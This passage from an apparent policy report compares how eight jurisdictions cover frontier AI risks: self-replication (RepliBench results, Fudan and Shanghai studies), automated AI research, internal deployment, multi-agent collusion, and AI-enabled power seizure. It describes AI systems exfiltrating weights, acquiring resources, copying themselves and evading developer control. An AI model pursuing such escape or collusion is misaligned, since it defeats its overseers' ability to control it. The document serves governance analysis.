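China's wording is the most dramatic. According to The Straits Times, TC260's 2024 framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. DLA Piper gives the entry's English name as "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The 2025 edition kept the scenario and added that it might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. China's grade is "named" because TC260 included replication in this scenario but gave it no countermeasure of its own. The grade is based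 on the 2025 text because the 2026 entry on model behaviour covers unauthorised resources, deception and refusal but not replication.

### What RepliBench measures

In April 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication. It uses 20 families of tasks to test four abilities that a model would need to spread without help: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting its weights out of secure storage, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

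Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model at the time, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did worst at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast.

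By December 2025, AISI had reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This doesn't mean that a model had a 60% chance of escaping, because a real attempt would need all four steps to succeed in order. If each step had a 60% chance and they were independent, all four would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The steps are not independent, though, since a model that is good at one is probably good at the others. A model that fails may also be able to try again, but real systems have defenders, which simplified tests do not. Current models are considerably more capable than those of 2025, so the 60% test result is better treated as a floor.

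Chinese researchers have measured different things under the name "self-replication". At the end of 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, created running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The models started with access to their own weights, so they largely avoided two of AISI's hardest steps, getting weights out of secure storage and obtaining resources. In September 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 models would make more copies of themselves than a task needed when under pressure, and more than half exceeded the study's safety limit.

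The Fudan and AISI tests measure whether a model can replicate itself, while the Shanghai test measures whether it is inclined to. A developer could truthfully report that its model passed a self-replication test without saying which kind, and no official text would prohibit this. The EU Code includes both ability and inclination in its lists, and a provider that took both lists seriously would run both kinds of test. A law that required only "testing for self-replication" would let the company choose which kind to run.

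### Two readings of China's wording

Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese state worries about AI escaping control, but there is good evidence that it does worry. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about loss of control in TC260's 2025 framework, which introduced the principle of preventing it. According to The Straits Times, a later expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. The commentary clarifies the principle's meaning, because TC260 also used the phrase "loss of control" in reference to weapons knowledge. The 2026 framework also calls for prompt action on risks to human survival and development.

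The World Internet Conference, a forum that the regulator organises, published a report warning of loss-of-control scenarios as AI approaches superintelligence. About 40 Chinese and international experts contributed, and the newsletter AI Safety in China quotes their view that advanced AI puts "even human survival" at risk. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that the regulator itself had flagged loss-of-control risks.

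President Xi Jinping has also taken up the subject. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has reason to pick the most encouraging statements. But the speech clearly had an effect. Xi asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and two months later TC260's principle on loss of control listed the same four.

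The more sceptical reading is that Chinese officials demand that any technology be "controllable", not just AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is about whether it could threaten humanity. The glossary from Tsinghua CISS also supports this reading, because it defines "loss of control" broadly enough to cover almost any abnormal operation.

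The slogans are ambiguous too. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* took the repeated phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. A decade earlier, Chinese officials used similar phrases about banking software and network equipment, where "controllable" largely meant that foreign suppliers could not interfere, so the slogan alone is weak evidence of worry about runaway AI.

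Chinese policy also tends to focus on everyday failures. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies classify and grade security incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's later report on agents maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, which AI Safety in China describes as a move from ad hoc warnings to more systematic governance. The 2026 framework's first priority is promoting innovation. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown that September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to SCSP.

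That last remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still suspect that a rival's proposal to slow down is a trick. Xi also repeated in Washington the same month that AI must stay under human control. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* is probably about right that Chinese leaders have raised the issue "but they haven't made up their mind".

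A crosswalk should record the risks China describes separately from the measures it recommends. The 2024 and 2025 frameworks describe a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. That is far too specific to be a routine demand for reliable technology, and it belongs under strict loss of control. The recommended measures, such as monitoring, human approval and the ability to block an agent, mostly suit deviation. Singapore has the same mismatch, since its experts describe systems that nobody can bring back under control, while its guidance for companies is about agents with too many permissions.

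### How the three risks compare

Autonomy has the widest coverage of the three, partly because rules on human oversight are older than worries about runaway AI. Those rules limit how much autonomy people give a system but barely address how much it is capable of, which matters more if a model can obtain permissions that nobody gave it. Self-replication has the thinnest coverage. In the EU, that coverage counts as binding only because providers must assess loss of control and the Code lists replication as one source of that risk.

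| Risk | EU | US federal | US states | China | UK | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Kinds of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Binding, as a source of loss of control | Guided | Binding, for cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight (New York from January 2027) | Guided | Guided | Guided | Binding for high-impact uses; otherwise named, plus a general duty | Guided | Uneven entry; entry without duty; scope gap where rules cover only certain uses |
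| Self-replication | Binding, as a source of loss of control | Named | Absent | Named (2025 text; provisional for 2026) | Guided, as a capability to test | Named | Named, plus a general duty | Guided | Missing entry; uneven entry; entry without duty |
| Loss of control | Binding | Guided, but missing from NIST's list | Binding, mostly above a harm threshold (New York from January 2027) | Guided | Guided | Guided, for faults in deployed agents | Named, plus a general duty | Guided | Uneven entry; entry without duty |

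## Do the lists cover AI research done by AI, and models used before release?

Only the EU requires companies to consider whether their models can automate AI research, and only California and New York have laws that expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models. China's TC260 mentions self-improving AI in a preface. Most other rules apply only once a product reaches the public, which may be months after the company began using it.

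This section covers both subjects because automated AI research happens inside companies, often with models unavailable to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how such models differ from public ones. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

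A model can stay in this stage for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites a METR estimate from May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no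 payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to their models.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

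The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading. A regulator that sees only released models could therefore miss the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this risk with two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

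On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which concludes that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true because the documentation assesses a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

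The announcement came in a filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Investors learned of it because of securities law, but no AI law in the eight jurisdictions would have required Anthropic to publish it.

Any government that wanted a similar threshold would have to decide what to measure. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, shows how much two reasonable measures can differ. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only researchers' work increases, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement, because the square root of nine is three.

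With somewhat different assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. A law that took effect when AI "doubled the speed of research" could apply very early or fairly late, depending on whether it meant how fast researchers work or how fast results arrive.

### Who lists automated AI research as a risk?

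The EU's Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Pistillo notes that a signatory's Model Report, the safety file it sends to the AI Office, must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. By the same reasoning as for self-replication, the ability to automate AI research counts as "binding", as a source of loss of control.

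None of NIST's twelve generative-AI risks concerns AI research, and the June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities. In October 2024, President Biden told the Commerce Department to test whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous capabilities. The United States has also endorsed the G7's Hiroshima Process commitments, which mention the risk of models "training other models". This is enough to rate the United States' coverage as "named", but no higher.

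California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not list automated research. They would cover a research system that evaded its developer's control and caused a catastrophe. But a model that doubled its company's rate of progress while following every instruction would not match any kind of incident in their definitions.

In the preface to its 2026 framework, TC260 says AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress exceed what people can foresee and control. No government has published a clearer description of the risk. However, the preface explains why the framework was written and doesn't place the risk in the classification or give companies countermeasures to follow.

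Among the framework's entries on the technology's own faults, the closest to AI research done by AI is about synthetic data, meaning AI-generated training data. TC260 warns that poor synthetic data can compound errors and make a model worse. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that AI will improve its successors too quickly. China's grade is "named" because of the preface.

Britain has endorsed the same G7 text as the United States, and its AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it would test whether AI systems could create models more powerful than themselves. Britain has given developers no specific advice on the subject, so it also rates "named". Singapore's frameworks for companies have no entry on automated research. Neither does South Korea's AI Basic Act, although its safety duty could cover it in principle. Japan rates "guided" because its business guidelines include the Hiroshima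 commitments. However, the phrase "training other models" is narrow and may not cover an AI system that designs experiments and writes the code while a human starts each training run.

Companies' own lists are more specific than most of these, and a government looking for a definition could use one of theirs. According to Pistillo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. One of Google's is met if a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.

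### When do the duties start?

According to GCSP, governments agree most strongly that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before public release. Testing then would protect customers, but a model that helps build its successor can have its main effect before the test is due.

It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models before release. The Act applies to companies that place such a model "on the market", which seems to exclude a model used only inside the company. For AI systems, "putting into service" is enough, and this includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for covering internal models, because a model needs tools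 and access to be useful for research, and adding them turns it into a system. Kwon and Casper also accept this argument.

The recital also supports the opposite view, because it exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. This exemption would cover a model that schedules staff holidays, but probably not one that writes most of the code for next year's commercial model. No court has ruled on the second case. Systems built only for scientific research are also exempt, though Kwon and Casper think that exemption should not cover work on commercial models.

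Geography may matter more than either exemption. Most frontier developers are American, and a company could keep an internal model, its users and its output outside the EU. Pistillo argues that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the system's research results. If they did not, the Act would probably not apply before release.

The Code applies more clearly to a model that the company intends to sell in the EU. Its duties then cover the model's whole life, including development, and only the Model Report is tied to release, as the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. Before release, as Kwon and Casper point out, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which describes the company's procedures and contains little about any particular model.

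SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their assessments before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use every three months. New York's amended law has nearly identical provisions.

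Neither law defines "extensively", so a company might set the threshold at ten engineers or a thousand, or count the hours the model works alone. The summaries also don't have to include test results, and Kwon and Casper find no way for either state to verify them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The two states could ask for similar figures, but so far publishing them is voluntary.

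The only federal coverage before release is the June 2026 order's optional 30 days of government access and the monitoring that the White House Accord's signatories promised. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill with the very broad definition of loss of control, would ban developers from deploying a model that had not gone through the government's evaluation programme. But it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the bill's other rules for years with an internal model before anyone noticed.

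China's security assessment and filing come before a public launch, and the Interim Measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. TC260's guidelines for developers cover earlier stages but are voluntary. British and Japanese advice also covers development before release. In Singapore, IMDA's framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, so an AI company could apply it to agents its own engineers use. South Korea's safety duty covers a system's whole life, but the AI Basic Act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so it is unclear whether the duty applies to a company that has not yet provided a system to anyone.

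### One model from January to July

Suppose an American company trains a model in January 2027 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass every compute threshold discussed so far. Its engineers use the model from February to June, mostly to design its successor, and the company releases the model worldwide on 1 July. The company has over $500 million in revenue and has signed both the EU Code and the White House Accord.

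| Jurisdiction | January: training | February to June: internal use | July: release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP; assess risks; protect the weights | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents | Send the Model Report before release |
| US federal | Voluntary monitoring | Voluntary monitoring; optional government access in June | No legal duty |
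| US states | Follow the published framework; register in New York | Review risks before "extensive" use; send quarterly summaries; report critical incidents | Publish a transparency report at or before release |
| China | No legal duty | No legal duty | Complete the security assessment and filing before launch |
| United Kingdom | No legal duty | Optional access for AISI | No legal duty |
| Singapore | No legal duty | Optional advice on agents | Optional testing with AI Verify |
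| South Korea | Unclear | Unclear | Manage risks and report the results to the ministry |
| Japan | Voluntary risk checks | Voluntary risk checks | Voluntary risk checks |

The engineers have used the model for four months by the time the US government gets its optional 30 days in June. The AI Office may first learn that the model helped design the next one from the Model Report, shortly before July. The company sends summaries to California and New York sooner, but these cover catastrophic risk and might not mention the research.

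The model will also change after it is assessed. If engineers adjust it every day and connect it to new tools, the April version may be much more capable than the one they assessed in February. The Code requires a new assessment when a change materially undermines the earlier one, and the two states let each developer set its own criteria for which changes require new disclosures. Under either approach, a company could treat each day's change as too small to require a new assessment or disclosure.

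Now suppose that in June the company cancels the release and keeps the model for its own research. The Chinese filing and the EU Model Report are never due, and the EU's other duties depend on the disputed reading of recital 97. The Californian and New York duties on internal use still apply. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a small reason to keep its strongest model private, but the income it would lose is probably a much stronger reason to release it.

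There are reasons to start duties late. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every experiment, but a weaker one against requiring companies to tell a regulator that a model exists and what they use it for. Regulators with the power to demand documents cannot use that power on a model they don't know about.

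| Risk | EU | US federal | US states | China | UK | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Kinds of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated AI research | Binding, as a source of loss of control | Named | Absent as a listed risk | Named, in a preface | Named | Absent from guidance for companies | Absent, apart from a general duty | Guided, for models that train other models | Missing entry; uneven entry; entry without duty |
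| Internal use | Binding before a planned EU release; disputed for models that stay internal | Guided | Binding (New York from January 2027) | Guided, for development | Guided | Guided, for organisations that use agents | Absent, apart from a general duty with an unclear start | Guided | Missing entry; entry without duty; scope gap where duties start at release |

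## Which catastrophic risks are missing from nearly every list?

Most of the eight jurisdictions' lists omit or only partly cover six severe risks: failures among many interacting AI agents, the use of AI to seize power, a gradual loss of human influence, military AI, the release of open-weight models, and an AI emergency that crosses borders. Experts surveyed in 2025 rated the concentration of power nearly as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice has the clearest entry on this risk for developers, but the entry is an example that they may dismiss.

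### Many agents at once

AI agents that are safe alone can do harm together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An example of miscoordination is two self-driving cars, trained on different road customs, that might each try to let an ambulance pass and end up blocking it. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as pricing agents learning to keep prices high.

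An ordinary mistake by one AI agent could cause a catastrophe if other agents react to it. Suppose 40 banks let agents manage their cash, with each agent instructed to protect its own bank. One agent misreads a news report and withdraws its bank's deposits from another bank. The other agents notice and do the same, and within minutes the payment system seizes up. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents cannot predict such dynamics. Testing these 40 agents one at a time would cover none of the 780 pairs that could interact.

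The EU's Code lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a signatory should consider. As with self-replication, this counts as "binding" because it is a source of loss of control. But each signatory assesses its own model, and the banks' agents might come from several companies. NIST's value-chain entry covers flawed components, not working systems that interact badly, and few federal documents mention multi-agent risks. California and New York have no entry for these risks.

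China's TC260 is a partial exception. Its 2026 framework has an entry on groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, connected vehicles and unmanned fleets. The entry lists causes that could turn one machine's fault into a systemic one, including flawed coordination protocols, unexpected group behaviour, infiltration by a malicious machine and cascading failures. This describes the banks' problem well, but the entry is under embodied AI, and the framework's entries on software agents each concern a single agent.

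None of the six research areas of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is about multi-agent failures, and South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's evaluation guide have no entry for them. Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to test their agents together as well as separately, which would help a bank check how its own agents interact with each other, but not how they interact with its rivals' agents.

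### Seizing or entrenching power

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries, and technicians to keep the networks on, and all of them can refuse. If a coup needs 10,000 people and its leaders can rely on only 500, it will probably fail. If AI systems could do the work of the other 9,500, the leaders would no longer need those people's cooperation. The leaders could be generals, the heads of an AI company, or an elected government that wants to avoid elections.

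The entries on loss of control do not cover a coup carried out with AI, because in such a coup the AI does exactly what its owners want. Making a model more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of it but could make a coup easier.

In the EU, providers can dismiss concentration of power because the Code mentions it only as an example in its open search for risks, though the AI Act bans a few tools of repression, such as social scoring. NIST's twelve risks do not include concentration of power, but a few other federal documents mention it. California's SB 53 excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, so a lawful federal expansion of AI surveillance would not count as a catastrophic risk, however harmful.

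TC260's nearest entry, on countries that cut off the supply of chips and software, concerns one state's power over others, not a small group's power over its own country. The main British, Singaporean, South Korean and Japanese documents have no entry on this risk. In total, six jurisdictions omit it, and the other two list it but attach no duty to it.

### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises this argument, which Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment". Economies, states and cultures currently need people's work, thought and consent, so people can strike, shop elsewhere or vote a government out. As AI replaces people in these roles, those checks weaken. Nobody has to plan this, because each decision can make sense on its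 own, as when a company replaces its staff to match a competitor's prices.

A state's incentives might change if its tax revenue came from different sources. A government that raises 70 of every 100 euros by taxing wages has good reason to keep workers employed, healthy and fairly content. If wages supplied only 10 euros and AI companies supplied most of the rest, the government would have more to fear from annoying the companies than from annoying workers.

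The main objection is that people's power doesn't depend only on their usefulness. Most pensioners do not work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. Citizens who saw their influence shrinking could tax AI profits, share out ownership or limit which decisions AI may make, and they would have AI advisers to help. The objection is fairly strong in a democracy with working courts and elections, provided people notice in time, but much weaker in a country where most of citizens' leverage comes from the threat to stop working.

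Chin counts gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but official lists cover only parts of it. The EU Code does not name it, though a provider could identify it through the Code's open search, which covers risks to society as a whole. NIST's entry on human-AI configuration is about individuals who rely too much on a system. SB 53 requires a single incident, and gradual loss of control doesn't involve one. TC260's derivative risks range from job losses to AI escaping human control, but they don't include AI that stays obedient while people become unnecessary.

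None of the eight jurisdictions lists the risk that citizens as a whole lose influence. Britain's AISI studies societal resilience, which is a broader subject. Singapore, South Korea and Japan ask for human oversight of particular systems, but citizens could lose influence even if every AI system in their country had a human supervisor. A crosswalk that matched this risk to "job losses" or "human oversight" would overstate its coverage.

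### Military AI and nuclear command

The CBRN entries are mainly about AI helping someone to make or use a weapon, not about how a state runs its own arsenal, so they do not cover the risk that AI could mislead officers about whether an attack is under way. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it was a false alarm. An officer today might receive a fluent AI summary of the same faulty data, with less time to question it. A person would still make the final decision, but perhaps with no independent information.

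The EU left military AI out of the AI Act on purpose. The Act's recitals explain that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. If the police later use an army's system, the Act applies to that use.

The US government has rules for its own forces instead. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Neither is addressed to AI developers, and SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity applies here too.

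TC260's framework has no entry on military AI, though its principle of keeping AI under human control is worded broadly enough to include weapons. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is important, but it does not cover early warning, targeting or conventional weapons, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

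Military AI is a scope gap, because governments know about the risk but deal with it outside the rules they write for AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts defence systems. Britain promised in its 2022 defence AI policy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons. Britain, Singapore, South Korea and Japan have endorsed a non-binding US-led declaration on military AI, but China has not. The declaration's final text, from November 2023, omits an early draft's call for human control over nuclear weapons.

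### Open-weight release

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* states that open-weight models cannot be contained after release and that others can fine-tune them to bypass safeguards. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and its developer finds a dangerous flaw, a fix that reaches 95% of them leaves 5,000 copies unrepaired, and the people who refuse the fix may well be the ones who want to keep the flaw. The developer of a closed model could fix the flaw for every user at once.

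TC260 describes the problem more directly than any other government body in this comparison. In its 2026 entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, it warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer had already noticed growing concern about the abuse of open models in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 entry, TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them. According to China Daily's interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, the framework also calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem.

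Under the EU's Code, a model's original developer has to consider its release strategy, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards, as possible sources of systemic risk. But under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it has none of a provider's duties. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but this would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

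In the United States, NIST's draft guidance on misuse discusses how developers of open models can apply its advice. California and New York do not list open release as a risk, but covered developers would have to consider catastrophic harm from open models as they would from closed ones. AISI studies safeguards for open models. Singapore, South Korea and Japan have no specific entry for open release in their main guidance or law for companies.

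Open release also lets independent researchers examine a model and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology, so strict limits on open release could worsen the concentration of power. A government can list open release as a source of risk without banning it.

### An emergency that crosses borders

A stolen model could run on rented servers in nine countries and attack hospitals in three others. Someone would have to confirm that the attacks are connected, tell cloud companies which accounts to close, and warn the hospitals not yet attacked. If eight countries shut down their servers within an hour but the ninth took two days, the model would have two days to spread again.

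Other fields have procedures for reporting emergencies that could cross borders. Governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. A convention agreed after the Chernobyl accident requires countries that join it to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. No international body has the same role for AI.

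Companies would have to report the attack, but to different authorities and by different deadlines. Signatories of the EU Code report to the AI Office, developers covered by the California and New York laws report to those states, and South Korea's largest developers report to the science ministry. Neither the US federal government nor Britain imposes a comparable duty.

Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends incident reporting. The Hiroshima commitments in Japan's guidelines ask developers to share information about incidents with governments and others. TC260 calls for emergency response systems and international cooperation, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, as a platform for aligning rules and standards. None of these texts makes anyone responsible for alerting other countries and coordinating their responses. A direct line between two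 governments would help them, but it might leave out the country hosting the servers.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most current legislation works within countries, not across them. This is a scope gap, because several laws cover the incident but impose duties only within national borders.

### What the experts rated as severe

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

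For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The four categories with the highest average severity among those with figures for both scenarios were:

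| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Governments already cover most of what worries experts most, including weapons, cyberattacks and many dangerous capabilities, but nearly all their lists omit power centralisation. Its interval overlaps heavily with the one for weapons and cyberattacks, and the experts expected safeguards to reduce it less than those risks. When all the participants chose their top three concerns, it came second. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because AI developers are often best placed to capture AI's benefits.

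The survey is less informative about the other five risks. Multi-agent risks have their own category, and their estimated chance of catastrophe, like that of all 24 categories, stayed at 5% or more even with safeguards. Gradual loss of influence is split between categories, including inequality and unemployment, which stayed at 11%. Autonomous weapons are part of the weapons category, but nuclear command has no separate figure. Open-weight release and emergency coordination have no category, so a researcher who relied on this survey to find gaps would miss both.

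The percentages are also much less reliable than they look. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although at least one required 800 million deaths rather than one million. About 79% of the survey's participants were from Europe or North America, so their views may be less suited to judging Asian lists.

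The categories are also hard to compare. A $100 billion loss and a global dictatorship both count as catastrophic, though few people would consider them equally bad. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% figure covers more than AI-assisted coups. The survey also had no question about how likely the same harms would be without AI.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against combining the figures into one total, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If they all described the same event, it would be 10%. The survey is good evidence that specialists take power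 concentration about as seriously as familiar security threats, but weak evidence of how likely any of these catastrophes is.

### Why governments leave them out

These risks may be missing because nobody is responsible for them. The trade publication TechTarget argues that security threats get attention early because they fit existing frameworks and someone is clearly responsible for them, which is rarely true of concentration of power. Hung and colleagues similarly found that US federal documents tend to have gaps where harm is complex or cumulative, or where responsibility is unclear. This explanation fits the banks' agents and the cross-border emergency very well, but not military AI, which defence ministries firmly control, or open-weight release, where the original developer is usually known.

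These risks may also be missing because they are hard to measure. Chin characterises CBRN risk as a direct path from a single system to harm, which suits tests of one model at a time. Multi-agent failures can't be traced to a single system, and in a gradual loss of influence the worst effects may be several steps removed from the AI. But this can't be the only reason, since the EU lists manipulation, which is also very hard to measure. Most lists also leave out open-weight release, even though testers can check how it might go wrong by trying to remove a model's safeguards.

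The third possibility is that governments would rather not list risks they pose themselves. The evidence is clearest for military AI, because the EU and South Korea wrote exemptions for it into law, although the EU also had a constitutional reason. The evidence is circumstantial for concentration of power. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code that names this risk, while California excludes lawful federal activity and TC260 blames other countries. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but legislators may have thought that constitutions and courts already deal with the abuse of power.

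Risks are probably left out most often because no agency is responsible for them. Governments' self-interest matters most for military AI and perhaps for concentration of power. A government can fix the first problem by making an agency responsible, but an agency is poorly placed to police the government that appoints it.

| Risk | EU | US federal | US states | China | UK | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Kinds of gap |
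| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent failures | Binding, as a source of loss of control | Named | Absent | Named, for groups of robots | Absent | Guided, for an organisation's own agents | Absent, apart from a general duty | Absent | Missing entry; uneven entry; scope gap for agents with different owners |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | Named, as an example in the Code | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from a general duty | Absent | Missing entry; entry without duty |
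| Gradual loss of human influence | Absent, though the Code's open search could reach it | Absent | Absent | Absent, though job losses are named | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from a general duty | Absent | Missing entry |
| Military AI and nuclear command | Absent; outside the AI Act | Binding on the armed forces, not on developers | Absent | Named, in a position paper | Guided, in defence policy | Named, in a declaration | Named, in a declaration; outside the AI Basic Act | Named, in a declaration | Missing entry; entry without duty; scope gap for military systems |
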